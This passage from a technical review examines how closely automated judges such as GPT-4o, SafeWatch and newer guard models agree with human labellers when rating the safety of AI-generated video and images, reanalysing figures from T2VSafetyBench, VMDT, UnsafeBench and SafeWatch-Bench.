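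Potter and colleagues report 92.9% agreement on temporal risk, well above their judge's average. They also found that the generators struggled to produce the coherent, changing scenes that a temporal violation requires. If most clips in the category were plainly harmless, a judge could agree with people on nearly all of them even if it could not recognise a temporal violation. As generators improve, more clips will contain the full sequence of a violation, and agreement measured on earlier clips could overstate how well the judge handles these newer ones.

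### Violations carried by sound

Many generators now produce sound along with the picture. A judge that sees only frames can't detect a spoken threat over footage of an empty street, or an invented statement in a politician's voice. A transcript would cover the words but omit screams, gunshots and tone of voice. Some violations also depend on the combination of sound and picture. For example, a cheerful song played over footage of a funeral for victims of an attack might mock them, even though the song and the silent footage are each harmless alone.

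Models that can process audio don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested generators that output sound and picture together. They first had three AI models (Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) judge the outputs, and planned to take the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 62.29% of outputs. The rest split two to one, so a different answer from either judge in the majority would have reversed the result. People who inspected the outputs found that the judges had failed to recognise harm that arose from the combination of sound and picture.

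Jiang and colleagues therefore based their reported results on human labels. Three trained experts independently labelled all 32,592 outputs, and the majority label was used. The experts were unanimous on 96.26% of outputs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers, was 0.933. Since the experts agreed so closely, ambiguous videos are unlikely to explain the models' disagreement, although the experts' shared training probably helped them agree. The labelling took 97,776 individual judgements, which few studies have the resources to collect.

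### A controlled comparison on violent video

Judging systems usually differ in their frames, sound and software tools all at once, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) held most of the system fixed. They used 799 clips (499 violent and 300 normal) from an existing dataset, XD-Violence. The clips come mostly from films, online video and news, and none of the results are for generated video.

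The systems had to decide whether a clip showed violence or danger that a security operator should look at. Several specialised models turned each clip into written observations. One described each four-second stretch of video, using one frame per second. Others detected objects such as weapons, labelled sounds, transcribed speech and marked threats or signs of distress. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, then made the decision. Mokhtari and colleagues varied how they gave the observations to Gemma and compared the results with a single audio-visual model that received the frames and soundtrack directly.

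| System | How it receives the evidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single audio-visual model | Frames and soundtrack | 0.968 |
| Flat text | All observations in one list, in order of time | 0.967 |
| Graph agent | Observations retrieved with tools, up to eight calls | 0.935 |
| Message passing | Reports from separate video, sound and speech agents | 0.930 |

The first two were effectively tied. The graph agent, which could search for a concept such as "gun" or open a time range, scored 0.032 below flat text (95% interval 0.019 to 0.046). A larger language model narrowed that gap to 0.023.

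Mokhtari and colleagues examined the 40 clips that the graph agent got wrong and flat text got right. In ten, the agent stopped before opening the part of the video that contained the incident. An agent that chooses where to look can therefore miss an event that its own system has already recorded. In nine others, it retrieved the decisive evidence and still answered "no". False object detections caused eight of its 13 false alarms, because a search returned the supposed weapon without the surrounding descriptions that made it implausible. The any-frame rule has a similar weakness, since one mistaken frame is enough to decide the verdict.

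Sound helped a little. On the 765 clips with speech or other non-musical sound, adding labelled sound events to flat text raised F1 by 0.012 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.021), or roughly a dozen fewer wrong verdicts. Speech alone added 0.005, which was too small to distinguish from chance. These gains look small given that the two human annotators relied on sound or speech for 85.5% and 93.9% of the clips with sound that they thought an operator should see. But the first annotator also relied on visual evidence for every such clip, so sound was never that annotator's only evidence. The experiment therefore can't show how much a judge without sound would lose on videos whose violation can only be heard.

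The choice of sound detector also matters. In segments where an annotator had relied on sound, the detector in this study, set to a moderately strict threshold, picked up a relevant sound in 76% of shootings but only 25% of fights and 11% of abuse. Its categories covered gunshots well but included little for blows or cries.

Written descriptions can introduce errors. Mokhtari and colleagues first instructed the describing model to report things such as weapons and fire only when they were visible. 91% of its descriptions ended with a statement that none were visible, sometimes just after mentioning a gun. A neutral instruction reduced the share of descriptions containing any negation to 6%.

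The study sampled one frame per second throughout, so it didn't test whether extra frames help. The closest evidence comes from a revised graph agent that received every video description at the start, along with a timeline and a summary of related observations. On a separate set of 151 clips, its F1 rose from 0.893 to 0.907, still well below the 0.946 for flat text. On the main test set, the revised agent scored 0.924, slightly lower than the original. The revision gave the agent more of the existing descriptions but didn't give the describing model more frames.

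The F1 of 0.967 at one frame per second came from clips in which incidents were easy to catch. The annotators marked an average of 2.6 and 3.3 separate incidents in each clip they flagged, so a system that missed one could often catch another. They also found most of the sampled clips clear-cut. A five-second generated clip with one brief violation gives a system far fewer chances to catch it, and the 1 − *d*/*s* formula is a better guide than this F1 to how often sampling will miss the violation.

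## How closely do general-purpose models agree with people about generated video?

General-purpose models and people judge similar shares of a generator's videos unsafe on average, but for a single kind of content those shares can differ by 20 percentage points or more. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. T2VSafetyBench (Miao et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with volunteers, and VMDT (Potter et al., 2025) had two researchers review GPT-4o's verdicts. Both judges are now old, and checks of newer ones are less encouraging.

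### GPT-4 and sixty volunteers

Miao and colleagues used their template with one frame per second and counted a video as unsafe if GPT-4 scored it above 50%. If GPT-4 described the video instead of answering in the required format, they repeated the query until it used that format.

The 60 volunteers were mostly students from a range of countries, and a second round of cross-validation followed their first ratings. They watched the full videos, while GPT-4 received a few stills and the prompt, so disagreements could come from different evidence as well as different judgement.

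The study exists in two versions. The preprint has 12 categories and gives correlations for four generators, with four videos per prompt. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has 14 categories because Miao and colleagues split temporal risk into its three types. They also named GPT-4o as the judge and tested nine generators on 689 prompts, with one video per prompt.

The table shows how well the model's ratings correlated with the volunteers'. The "largest gap" is the biggest difference in percentage points, for any one generator, between the share of videos the model rated unsafe and the share the volunteers rated unsafe.

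| Category | Preprint correlation | Preprint largest gap | NeurIPS correlation | NeurIPS largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 0.845 | 8.1 | 0.808 | 7.0 |
| Borderline pornography | 0.867 | 5.4 | 0.802 | 21.8 |
| Violence | 0.832 | 11.3 | 0.868 | 8.9 |
| Gore | 0.856 | 4.9 | 0.806 | 16.4 |
| Disturbing content | 0.602 | 24.4 | 0.759 | 26.7 |
| Public figures | 0.818 | 10.1 | 0.896 | 11.1 |
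| Discrimination | 0.829 | 8.7 | 0.759 | 18.0 |
| Political sensitivity | 0.709 | 20.6 | 0.800 | 6.7 |
| Copyright and trademark | 0.880 | 11.3 | 0.717 | 47.6 |
| Illegal activities | 0.682 | 7.2 | 0.821 | 16.0 |
| Misinformation | 0.755 | 6.8 | 0.726 | 18.4 |
| Temporal risk, all types | 0.889 | 9.3 | – | – |
| Sequential action | – | – | 0.752 | 14.5 |
| Dynamic variation | – | – | 0.702 | 28.6 |
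| Coherent contextual | – | – | 0.627 | 25.0 |
| Average | 0.826 | – | 0.775 | – |

In the preprint, Miao and colleagues noted that most of the correlations exceeded 0.8 and concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable choice for large-scale evaluation. They drew the same conclusion in the NeurIPS version but cited a figure of 0.75 instead. The correlation exceeds 0.8 in only six of that version's 14 categories.

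The ranking of the categories also changed, and a category's high correlation in one version was a poor guide to its correlation in the next. Temporal risk and copyright had the two highest correlations in the preprint, but copyright and two of the three temporal types have the three lowest in the NeurIPS version. The prompts and generators changed between versions, and the judge may have too, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

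The gaps are larger in the NeurIPS version partly because its samples are smaller. The main generators' copyright rates are all multiples of 1/21, which implies about 21 videos per generator, so one video changes a rate by almost five percentage points.

### Why temporal risk correlated so well

The 0.889 figure for temporal risk seems surprising for a judge that was given one frame per second. It may be because the volunteers called 90.6% of Pika's videos in this category unsafe, but no more than 4.3% of the videos from any of the other three generators. Miao and colleagues attribute this difference to Pika's greater ability to render continuous change.

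If a judge ignored the frames and called every Pika video unsafe and every other video safe, its verdicts would correlate with the volunteers' at about 0.86, assuming equal numbers of videos from each generator. Most of the reported correlation could therefore come from identifying which generator could produce unsafe content at all, which a judge could do from general video quality.

This calculation assumes that Miao and colleagues pooled yes-or-no verdicts on individual videos from all four generators. The other figures suggest that they used individual videos, because correlating only the four pairs of generator rates for disturbing content would give about 0.87, far above the 0.602 they report.

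The NeurIPS results fit this explanation. More of the nine generators could produce temporal violations, so knowing which one made a video was less useful for predicting whether it was unsafe, and the correlations fell to between 0.627 and 0.752.

### Where GPT-4 flags less than people do

Disturbing content, which covers grotesque and horror imagery, had the lowest correlation in the preprint. GPT-4 labeled 73.4% of Pika's videos in this category unsafe, while the volunteers labeled 97.8% unsafe. GPT-4 therefore missed about 25% to 27% of the videos that the volunteers considered unsafe, depending on how many of the few videos they considered safe it also flagged.

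Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not recognize what frightens people in scenes without explicit content such as gore. That would explain why it flagged fewer Pika videos than the volunteers did, and why it fell short by a smaller margin, about ten percentage points, for Gen2 and Stable Video Diffusion. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 flagged more Open-Sora videos than the volunteers did (93.0% against 83.2%).

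In the NeurIPS version, the correlation for disturbing content rose to 0.759, but the judge still flagged too little, with a rate below the volunteers' for seven of the nine generators. For Vidu, the judge's rate was 22.2%, compared with 48.9% for the volunteers.

A judge's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be consistently biased, as GPT-4o's were for gore. Its rate was below the volunteers' for all nine generators, averaging 33.5% against their 43.9%. The two sets of rates still correlate at about 0.97, because lowering every rate by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. A study that used this judge would rank the generators for gore in nearly the right order but report that all of them were safer than people thought.

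Overall rates can also be close when the correlation is low. Illegal activities had the second-lowest correlation in the preprint, at 0.682, but the rates from GPT-4 and the volunteers differed by only 3.2 points on average. They evidently disagreed about many individual videos, but the disagreements roughly cancelled out. That would be good enough for estimating a rate on those videos, but not necessarily on a different set, where the misses and false alarms might not balance.

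### Where GPT-4 flags more than people do

The judge, GPT-4o, had the user's prompt, and some of its excess flags seem to come from reading it. The clearest case is coherent contextual risk, the category that includes the Times Square billboard. GPT-4o flagged this risk more often than the volunteers did for all nine generators, averaging 40.8% against their 27.3%.

Miao and colleagues attribute the low correlation in this category to GPT-4's limited ability to understand content that emerges over time. But a judge that failed to connect the elements should have missed violations, and GPT-4 reported 50% more than people did. A judge that inferred the meaning from the prompt would report violations that people did not see whenever a generator failed to render what the user asked for.

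The pattern is similar for public figures. The volunteers' rate in the preprint was only 87.2%, because some of Open-Sora's celebrities were unrecognisable, while GPT-4's was 97.3%. Miao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 applied a looser standard. Alternatively, GPT-4 may not have needed to recognise a face when the prompt named the person.

The largest gaps are in copyright. In the NeurIPS version, GPT-4o flagged 85.7% of Kling's videos and the volunteers flagged 38.1%, which works out to 18 and 8 of 21 videos. GPT-4o must therefore have flagged at least 10 of the 13 videos that the volunteers considered acceptable, a false-positive rate of at least 77%. The gap for Vidu was just as large.

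A prompt that names a brand might again explain the excess, since a generator can easily produce a shoe without a legible logo. But the prompt can't explain all the copyright results. For Stable Video Diffusion, GPT-4o flagged fewer copyright videos than the volunteers did (76.2% against 95.2%). The preprint also shows no excess for Kling, whose copyright rates were between 84% and 90% for both GPT-4 and people.

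### Which generator is the least safe?

Readers often use a benchmark to compare products, so a change in the ranking can matter more than an error in the rates. In the preprint, GPT-4's judgments and the volunteers' judgments placed different generators last overall.

| Generator | Average unsafe rate, GPT-4 | Average unsafe rate, volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| Pika | 53.4% | 59.0% |
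| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| Gen2 | 39.7% | 40.9% |

GPT-4 ranked Open-Sora first by half a point, nearly a tie, while the volunteers ranked Pika first by almost seven points. GPT-4's main failure was missing a difference that people found substantial.

GPT-4 ranked Pika and Open-Sora in the opposite order from the volunteers only because of the disturbing content category. In that category, its figure was about 24 points lower than the volunteers' for Pika and 10 points higher for Open-Sora. Over the other 11 categories, GPT-4's averages were 51.6% for Pika and 50.3% for Open-Sora, the same order as the volunteers'.

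The reversal is absent from the NeurIPS version, where both GPT-4o and the volunteers rated Open-Sora the least safe (58.0% and 61.9%). They also agreed on the next three places and on the two safest generators. Their rankings differed only in the middle, where GPT-4o placed Luma seventh and the volunteers placed it fifth. Their overall averages differed by no more than 5.3 points for any generator.

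GPT-4o flagged too little gore and too much coherent contextual risk, and these errors partly cancel in those averages. Its ranking of generators was much less reliable within single categories. GPT-4o and the volunteers disagreed on the worst generator in four of the preprint's 12 categories and five of the 14 in the NeurIPS version. A claim such as "this product is the worst for misinformation" therefore needs support from human labels, even if the judge ranks products well overall.

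### GPT-4o and two reviewers

For VMDT, Potter and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether ten frames from each video showed "direct and explicit harmful" content in a named risk category. They told it to give a short reason and then answer yes or no, and they refined their instructions after reading its answers.

Two researchers independently reviewed 435 of the verdicts, about a tenth of the total, and marked whether they agreed with each one. One agreed with 83.4% and the other with 87.6%, an average of 85.5%.

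| Category | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Nudity and attire | 95.8% |
| Illegal or non-consensual pornography | 94.3% |
| Temporal risk | 92.9% |
| Harmful beliefs | 91.4% |
| Sensitive themes (such as self-harm) | 88.2% |
| Child sexual abuse material | 87.1% |
| Intellectual property and branding | 86.0% |
| Political content | 83.8% |
| Media types (such as defamatory text) | 83.3% |
| Offensive content | 81.7% |
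| Physical harm (such as seizures) | 77.1% |
| Substance use | 72.6% |
| Violence and weapons | 72.4% |

With about 33 verdicts per category, a figure near 72% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The gap between nudity and violence is probably real, but most of the differences in the middle of the table could be due to chance.

Violence ranks lowest in VMDT but had one of the better correlations in both versions of T2VSafetyBench, which may be because the two define it differently. T2VSafetyBench defined violence as physical aggression, harm or brutality. The VMDT category also covers portrayals of guns, knives and blood, so the reviewers had to decide whether a weapon on screen amounted to direct and explicit harm. Two competent people could easily disagree about that, and so could a person and a model.

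### What 85.5% agreement establishes

Potter and colleagues also report an agreement of 0.830 between the two reviewers. If that means the reviewers gave the same answer on 83% of verdicts, then both accepted GPT-4o's verdict about 77% of the time, both rejected it about 6% of the time, and they split on the remaining 17%. Human disagreement therefore limits how high any judge could score on this test, and GPT-4o already agreed with each reviewer about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

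That is a respectable result for the judge, but it is weak evidence that the reported rates are accurate, because the agreement rate doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. GPT-4o flagged about 32% of the videos that the seven generators returned. If the 14.5% of verdicts that an average reviewer rejected were all false alarms, the true rate would be about 17%. If they were all misses, it would be about 46%. The true rate is presumably between the two, and counting the rejected "yes" and "no" verdicts separately would narrow the range.

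Agreement in the mid-80s also sounds better than it is. If the reviewers and GPT-4o both considered 32% of videos harmful, chance alone would produce agreement of about 56%, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.67. *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2026) reports similar figures for judgments of whether videos followed their prompts, rather than safety. Three VLMs agreed with a human annotator on 84% to 85% of 200 videos, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.70.

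Another weakness of the VMDT review is that the reviewers knew the verdict before they gave their own. When a video is ambiguous, accepting a verdict is easier than contradicting it, especially if it comes with a plausible reason. This would raise agreement by an unknown amount. Miao and colleagues avoided the problem by having volunteers rate the videos themselves. Potter and colleagues could have measured the effect by hiding the verdicts for half of the sample and comparing agreement between the two halves.

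### What a correlation across seven generators establishes

Potter and colleagues also compared overall safety scores for the seven generators and found a correlation of 0.765 between GPT-4o's scores and the human ones, with a p-value of 0.045. Because there are only seven generators, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.03 to 0.96. The result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no correlation to a nearly perfect one.

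The human scores were imprecise because each generator had only about 62 of the 435 reviewed verdicts, which gives a rate near 30% a margin of error of about 11 points. Such noise usually lowers a correlation, so GPT-4o may have ranked the generators better than the correlation of 0.765 suggests. Labelling more videos from each generator would reduce the noise, but substantially narrowing the interval around the correlation would require testing more generators.

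Potter and colleagues report the same correlation, 0.765, for a different judge that scored whether generated videos matched their prompts. The repeated value might be a copying error, but the safety judge's figures are at least consistent with each other, since a correlation of 0.765 across seven points does give a p-value of 0.045.

### Checks of judges from 2026

*VPA-Guard* directly compares a newer judge, the open model Qwen3.5-VL, with people on generated video, and reports weaker agreement than the results from 2024 and 2025. Three experts and the model used the same five-point rubric to rate the harmfulness of the input image, the text prompt, the two together, and the output video.

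The judge's ratings matched the experts' least closely on the output video, the item that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The correlation was 0.546 (0.560 when calculated on ranks). Squaring 0.546 gives about 0.30, so the judge's scores account for only about 30% of the variation in the experts' scores.

The videos themselves may be lowering the correlation between the judge's severity ratings and the experts'. In *VPA-Guard*, attack success rates before any added defence range from 74.8% for Veo 3.1 to 100% for Wan 2.7. If nearly every video is harmful, the ratings vary little, and small differences of opinion about severity can lower the correlation even when the judge and the experts agree on what counts as a violation. Comparing their yes-or-no verdicts would show whether they do agree, and whether the experts accepted the 100% rate for Wan 2.7.

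The three 2026 judges that Jiang and colleagues tested were unanimous on only 62.29% of outputs, which limits how accurate they can have been. When three yes-or-no verdicts are split, at least one contradicts the expert label, so the judges made at least one error on each of the remaining 37.71% of outputs. Their average error rate must therefore be at least a third of that, or 12.6%. If the lone dissenter was right every time, the average would be at least 25.1%. Any errors that all three judges shared would raise either figure.

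By the same arithmetic, pairs of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested as judges agreed on about 75% of outputs on average, while pairs of experts agreed on about 97.5%. Some of the models' errors involved sound and picture together, so the gap may be smaller for silent video.

Close agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. The three judges in *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* agreed with one another on 91% to 93% of videos, noticeably more often than any of them agreed with the annotator. They evidently shared some mistakes, or at least some differences from the annotator. Replacing one judge with another, or taking a majority vote, would not remove these shared differences.

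## How accurate are models trained to moderate images and video?

A model trained for moderation is usually more accurate than a general-purpose one on test data that resembles its training data. Its advantage shrinks on other material and sometimes disappears. Training can also make a model flag many more acceptable videos, and this may not be visible in an average accuracy score.

The best-labelled evidence is about still images. It applies to video too, because many judges examine one frame at a time.

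### Real and generated images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images. Half came from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. The researchers searched both with keywords for 11 categories in the content policy of OpenAI's DALL·E image generator. About 60% of the images turned out to be acceptable.

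Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, which indicates only moderate agreement and is far below the 0.933 that Jiang and colleagues' experts reached on video, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors are probably due to doubtful labels. The researchers also discarded images they couldn't call safe or unsafe, such as blurry ones, which removed 29% of the generated images but only 13% of the real ones. A judge in an attack study also has to classify malformed outputs, so this test may have been easier than judging in an attack study.

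Three of the classifiers were VLMs. Of these, GPT-4V did best, with an overall F1 of 0.709, against 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA. GPT-4V scored only 0.61 when the prompt simply asked it to classify an image as safe or unsafe, but 0.71 when the prompt gave the policy's definitions and told it to set aside its own.

The other five were conventional image classifiers, and none covered all 11 categories. Q16 covered the most, with nine. Researchers often pair it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. The pair had an F1 of 0.665 on the categories it covers.

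| Category | GPT-4V, real | GPT-4V, generated | Q16, real | Q16, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 | – | – |
| Shocking | 0.724 | 0.875 | 0.630 | 0.836 |
| Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Illegal activity | 0.897 | 0.701 | 0.681 | 0.497 |
| Political | 0.605 | 0.909 | 0.271 | 0.597 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.517 | 0.416 |
| Deception | 0.827 | 0.422 | 0.762 | 0.384 |
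| Self-harm | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Health | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.144 | 0.615 |
| Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Spam | 0.718 | 0.171 | – | – |

Hateful images were especially difficult for both classifiers. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the acceptable images in that category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, while Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

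### Are generated images harder to judge?

The table doesn't settle this. GPT-4V's overall F1 was almost the same on real images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707), but its scores in individual categories differed widely between the two. In all nine categories that both models cover, Q16's score moved in the same direction as GPT-4V's. This suggests that the two sets of images differed in ways that would affect any classifier.

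One such difference could be the share of unsafe images, because F1 depends on it. A classifier that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable images has an F1 of 0.80 if half the images are violations, but only 0.44 if a tenth are. The fall in GPT-4V's F1 on spam, from 0.718 to 0.171, might therefore be due more to how little generated spam there was than to GPT-4V itself.

Sexual content gives a clearer comparison, since seven classifiers covered it and all of them faced the same images.

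| Classifier | F1 on real sexual content | F1 on generated sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |

A change in the share of violations would tend to move all the scores in the same direction, but two rose and five fell. Training data explains part of this difference. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, which were trained on real photographs, did worse on generated images, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them.

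Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity and found two features common among the generated ones. Many had an artistic style, such as a painted nude, and others were grids of smaller pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real unsafe images that the classifiers had recognised, redrew them as oil paintings at six strengths, and arranged them in grids of three sizes. They discarded sets in which the redrawing had changed the content, leaving 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the painted style grew stronger and as the grids grew larger.

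The experiment was small, but it changed one feature at a time, so it is better evidence than the comparison between two collections. For video, the result for artistic style matters more than the result for grids, because people often ask generators for animation, while grids appear mainly in image galleries. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe when painted. They labelled it as unsafe, so a classifier built to a more permissive policy would be marked wrong for following that policy.

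They also tested robustness by altering images that each classifier had got right. Random noise changed almost no verdicts, except for LLaVA, which changed about 5%. Alterations tailored to a classifier changed far more, though they were nearly invisible to people. Averaged over three kinds of tailored alteration, NudeNet kept the right verdict on only 7% of real images and 5% of generated ones, while LLaVA kept it on 65% and 57%. Every classifier in this test except InstructBLIP was easier to mislead on generated images. GPT-4V wasn't part of the test because tailored alterations require access to a model's internals. Ordinary generated images don't contain these alterations, so the result for random noise is more relevant to most evaluations.

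### The advantage of familiar data

Qu and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on 80% of the images and tested them on the remaining 20% and on five outside datasets.

| Classifier | F1 on UnsafeBench images | Average F1 on outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a simple trained layer per category | 0.859 | 0.752 |
| PerspectiveVision (LLaVA with further training) | 0.844 | 0.836 |
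| GPT-4V, no extra training | 0.717 | 0.830 |

The simple classifier did best on familiar data and worst on other data. PerspectiveVision's performance held up better, but its lead over GPT-4V shrank from 0.127 on familiar data to 0.006 on other data. A researcher who saw only the results on familiar data would expect the models to judge other data much better than they did.

The same caution applies to newer results on this benchmark. Zhu and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.82 for GuardReasoner-Omni, whose training data included UnsafeBench images. Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, scored 0.18 in their tests. These scores partly measure how well each model had learned the benchmark's policy, which is useful to know only if the policy under test is similar.

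### SafeWatch on generated video

For video, the most detailed comparison comes from SafeWatch-Bench, the dataset that Chen and colleagues built to train and test SafeWatch. Its test set has 830 real videos and 590 generated ones. All the generated videos are under ten seconds long.

The table gives category accuracy on the generated clips, in percent. Llama Guard 3 Vision is an earlier Meta guard model that accepts images. The last column is the estimated score of a judge that never flags anything.

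| Category | SafeWatch | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 90.2 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 20.0 |
| Abuse | 53.3 | 36.3 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Violence | 71.2 | 63.8 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Misinformation | 63.9 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Illegal activities | 76.2 | 49.1 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Extremism | 77.3 | 18.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Average | 72.0 | 44.8 | 26.7 | 18.3 |

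Each category in the dataset has five or six subcategories, one of which consists of acceptable videos. If every subcategory counts equally, a judge that flags nothing scores 20.0% or 16.7%. Llama Guard 3 Vision got exactly one of these two scores in every category when Chen and colleagues shuffled and reworded the policies, so it had probably stopped flagging anything.

GPT-4o scored 15.7% on misinformation and 18.3% on extremism, no better than a baseline that flags nothing. Llama Guard 3 Vision was competent on sexual content but did no better than the baseline in the other five categories.

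Generated clips were no harder to moderate than real ones on average. SafeWatch scored 72.6% on the real videos and GPT-4o scored 43.4%. SafeWatch's average was 0.6 points lower on generated video, according to Chen and colleagues' tables, although their text says it was 18% lower. The tables show an 18-point drop in one category, abuse, where they say the generators did poorly at rendering what the prompts described.

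Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare each generated clip with its prompt, and discarded the 57.3% that failed to show the main points. A judge's usual material isn't filtered this way. In an attack study, such clips stay in, and the judge has to decide whether they violate the policy.

### Category accuracy and yes-or-no verdicts

GPT-4o's average of 44.8% is for category accuracy, which requires a judge to name the right policy. If a judge flags a beating as violence and the reference label is abuse, it gets no credit, although a study that counts any violation would mark the answer correct. GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts may therefore have been right more than 44.8% of the time.

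Chen and colleagues also report an F1 across all categories, which was 80.5% for SafeWatch and 75.9% for GPT-4o on generated clips. SafeWatch's lead is 4.6 points on this measure, compared with 27.2 for category accuracy. LlavaGuard, an image guard model, had a category accuracy of 22.9% but an F1 of 71.0%. It may often have noticed a violation but assigned it to the wrong policy.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 44% to 82.2% when Chen and colleagues asked only for a yes-or-no flag and category labels, without a description or explanation. SafeWatch's accuracy also rose, to 91.4%. This test combined real and generated videos, but that can't explain GPT-4o's improvement, because it had scored about the same on each type under the standard instructions.

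GPT-4o's accuracy more likely rose because the shorter format made its answers easier to count as correct than because writing a description first had been hurting its judgement. Better judgement should have raised its F1 too, but F1 fell slightly, to 74.1%. A correct yes-or-no flag may have counted as accurate even when the category was wrong. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have listed more categories per video, which would include the right one more often but also add wrong ones. Either would raise accuracy without raising F1.

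If a study counts any violation as a successful attack, 82.2% is therefore probably a better guide to GPT-4o's performance than 44.8%. This doesn't hold for a study of misinformation, because GPT-4o still scored only 45.6% on that category in the shorter format.

### Who decided the right answers?

Six models proposed and debated the reference labels for SafeWatch-Bench until they reached consensus, with a stronger model such as GPT-4o as referee. People then checked a sample of videos from each batch of 64. They rejected 448 of 3,247 batches on the first check and discarded 106 that failed a second time. The test videos came from batches that passed, but people may not have checked the label on every test video.

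This arrangement favours SafeWatch, especially because it is built on InternVL2-8B, one of the six labelling models. Some of its 72.0% may come from sharing the labellers' mistakes. However, human reviewers preferred the consensus annotations to GPT-4o's own in 85% of 1,280 comparisons, so the labels were probably better than those a single general model would have produced.

SafeWatch beat GPT-4o by 1.6 to 35.4 points on all five existing collections of real video that Chen and colleagues tried, but this is only a partial check because at least four of the five were also sources for SafeWatch's own dataset. In a fairer test, on three policies absent from its training, SafeWatch led by 2 to 11 points. It scored 81.8% on child safety against GPT-4o's 77.0%, 87.8% on firearms against 85.6%, and 78.5% on road accidents against 67.3%.

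### Guard models on generated video in 2026

Nahin and colleagues tested newer models on the generated videos in SafeWatch-Bench and changed the scoring. They moved the acceptable videos out of the six unsafe categories and into a separate class. Any other label for a video in that class is a false alarm, so the false-positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy on that class.

| Model | Average accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy on misinformation | False-positive rate |
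|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 76.4% | 20.5% |
| OmniGuard-3B, retrained on this dataset | 67.7% | 88.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, retrained on this dataset | 65.6% | 85.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.9% | 29.3% | 12.9% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 16.4% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 25.3% | 11.5% |
| OmniGuard-3B, original | 47.6% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, original | 38.4% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

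SafeLens had the highest average, but it wrongly flagged one in five acceptable clips, more than twice the rate of GPT-5.4. In a study where most clips are acceptable, GPT-5.4 could easily give the more accurate attack success rate, even though its average is 17.6 points lower. Using SafeLens's fast stage alone is a reasonable compromise, with an average of 73.1% and a false-positive rate of 12.4%.

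Retraining made both models stricter. They flagged more of the clips that the dataset labels as violations, but also more ordinary clips. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on misinformation rose from 3.1% to 85.3%, while its false-positive rate rose from 4.4% to 55.0%. OmniGuard-3B changed in the same direction. Both models' average accuracy still went up because six of the seven classes in the average are unsafe.

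False-negative rates are harder to work out, because a violent clip that a model labels as extremism counts as an error here, even though a yes-or-no judge would have caught it. GPT-5.4's 16.4% on misinformation is therefore the lowest its recall could be if it only had to say whether those clips were harmful.

SafeWatch's average accuracy fell from 72.0% in the original paper to 59.5% in the retest, and its accuracy on illegal activities fell from 76.2% to 23.1%. Removing the acceptable videos can't explain a drop that large, but requiring a single answer per video might, since about 29% of the benchmark's test videos violate more than one policy.

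The retest kept the labels from SafeWatch-Bench, including their errors. SafeLens also had some advantage because Nahin and colleagues filtered its training data using the real half of the same benchmark's test set. On that half, SafeLens reached 82.9% with a lower confidence threshold. The 76.7% on generated clips is the fairer figure, because those clips were not used for filtering.

Zhu and colleagues provide a second result for generated video, using SafeSora, a dataset of prompts paired with the output of text-to-video models. The larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 57.9%, compared with 51.2% for the best competing model they tested. GuardReasoner-Omni had trained on SafeSora data, so unfamiliarity can't explain its low score. Unlike a normal judge, though, the model was assessing the user's request, with prompt and video together, so its errors may concern the text as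 much as the video.

### Guard models on real video in 2026

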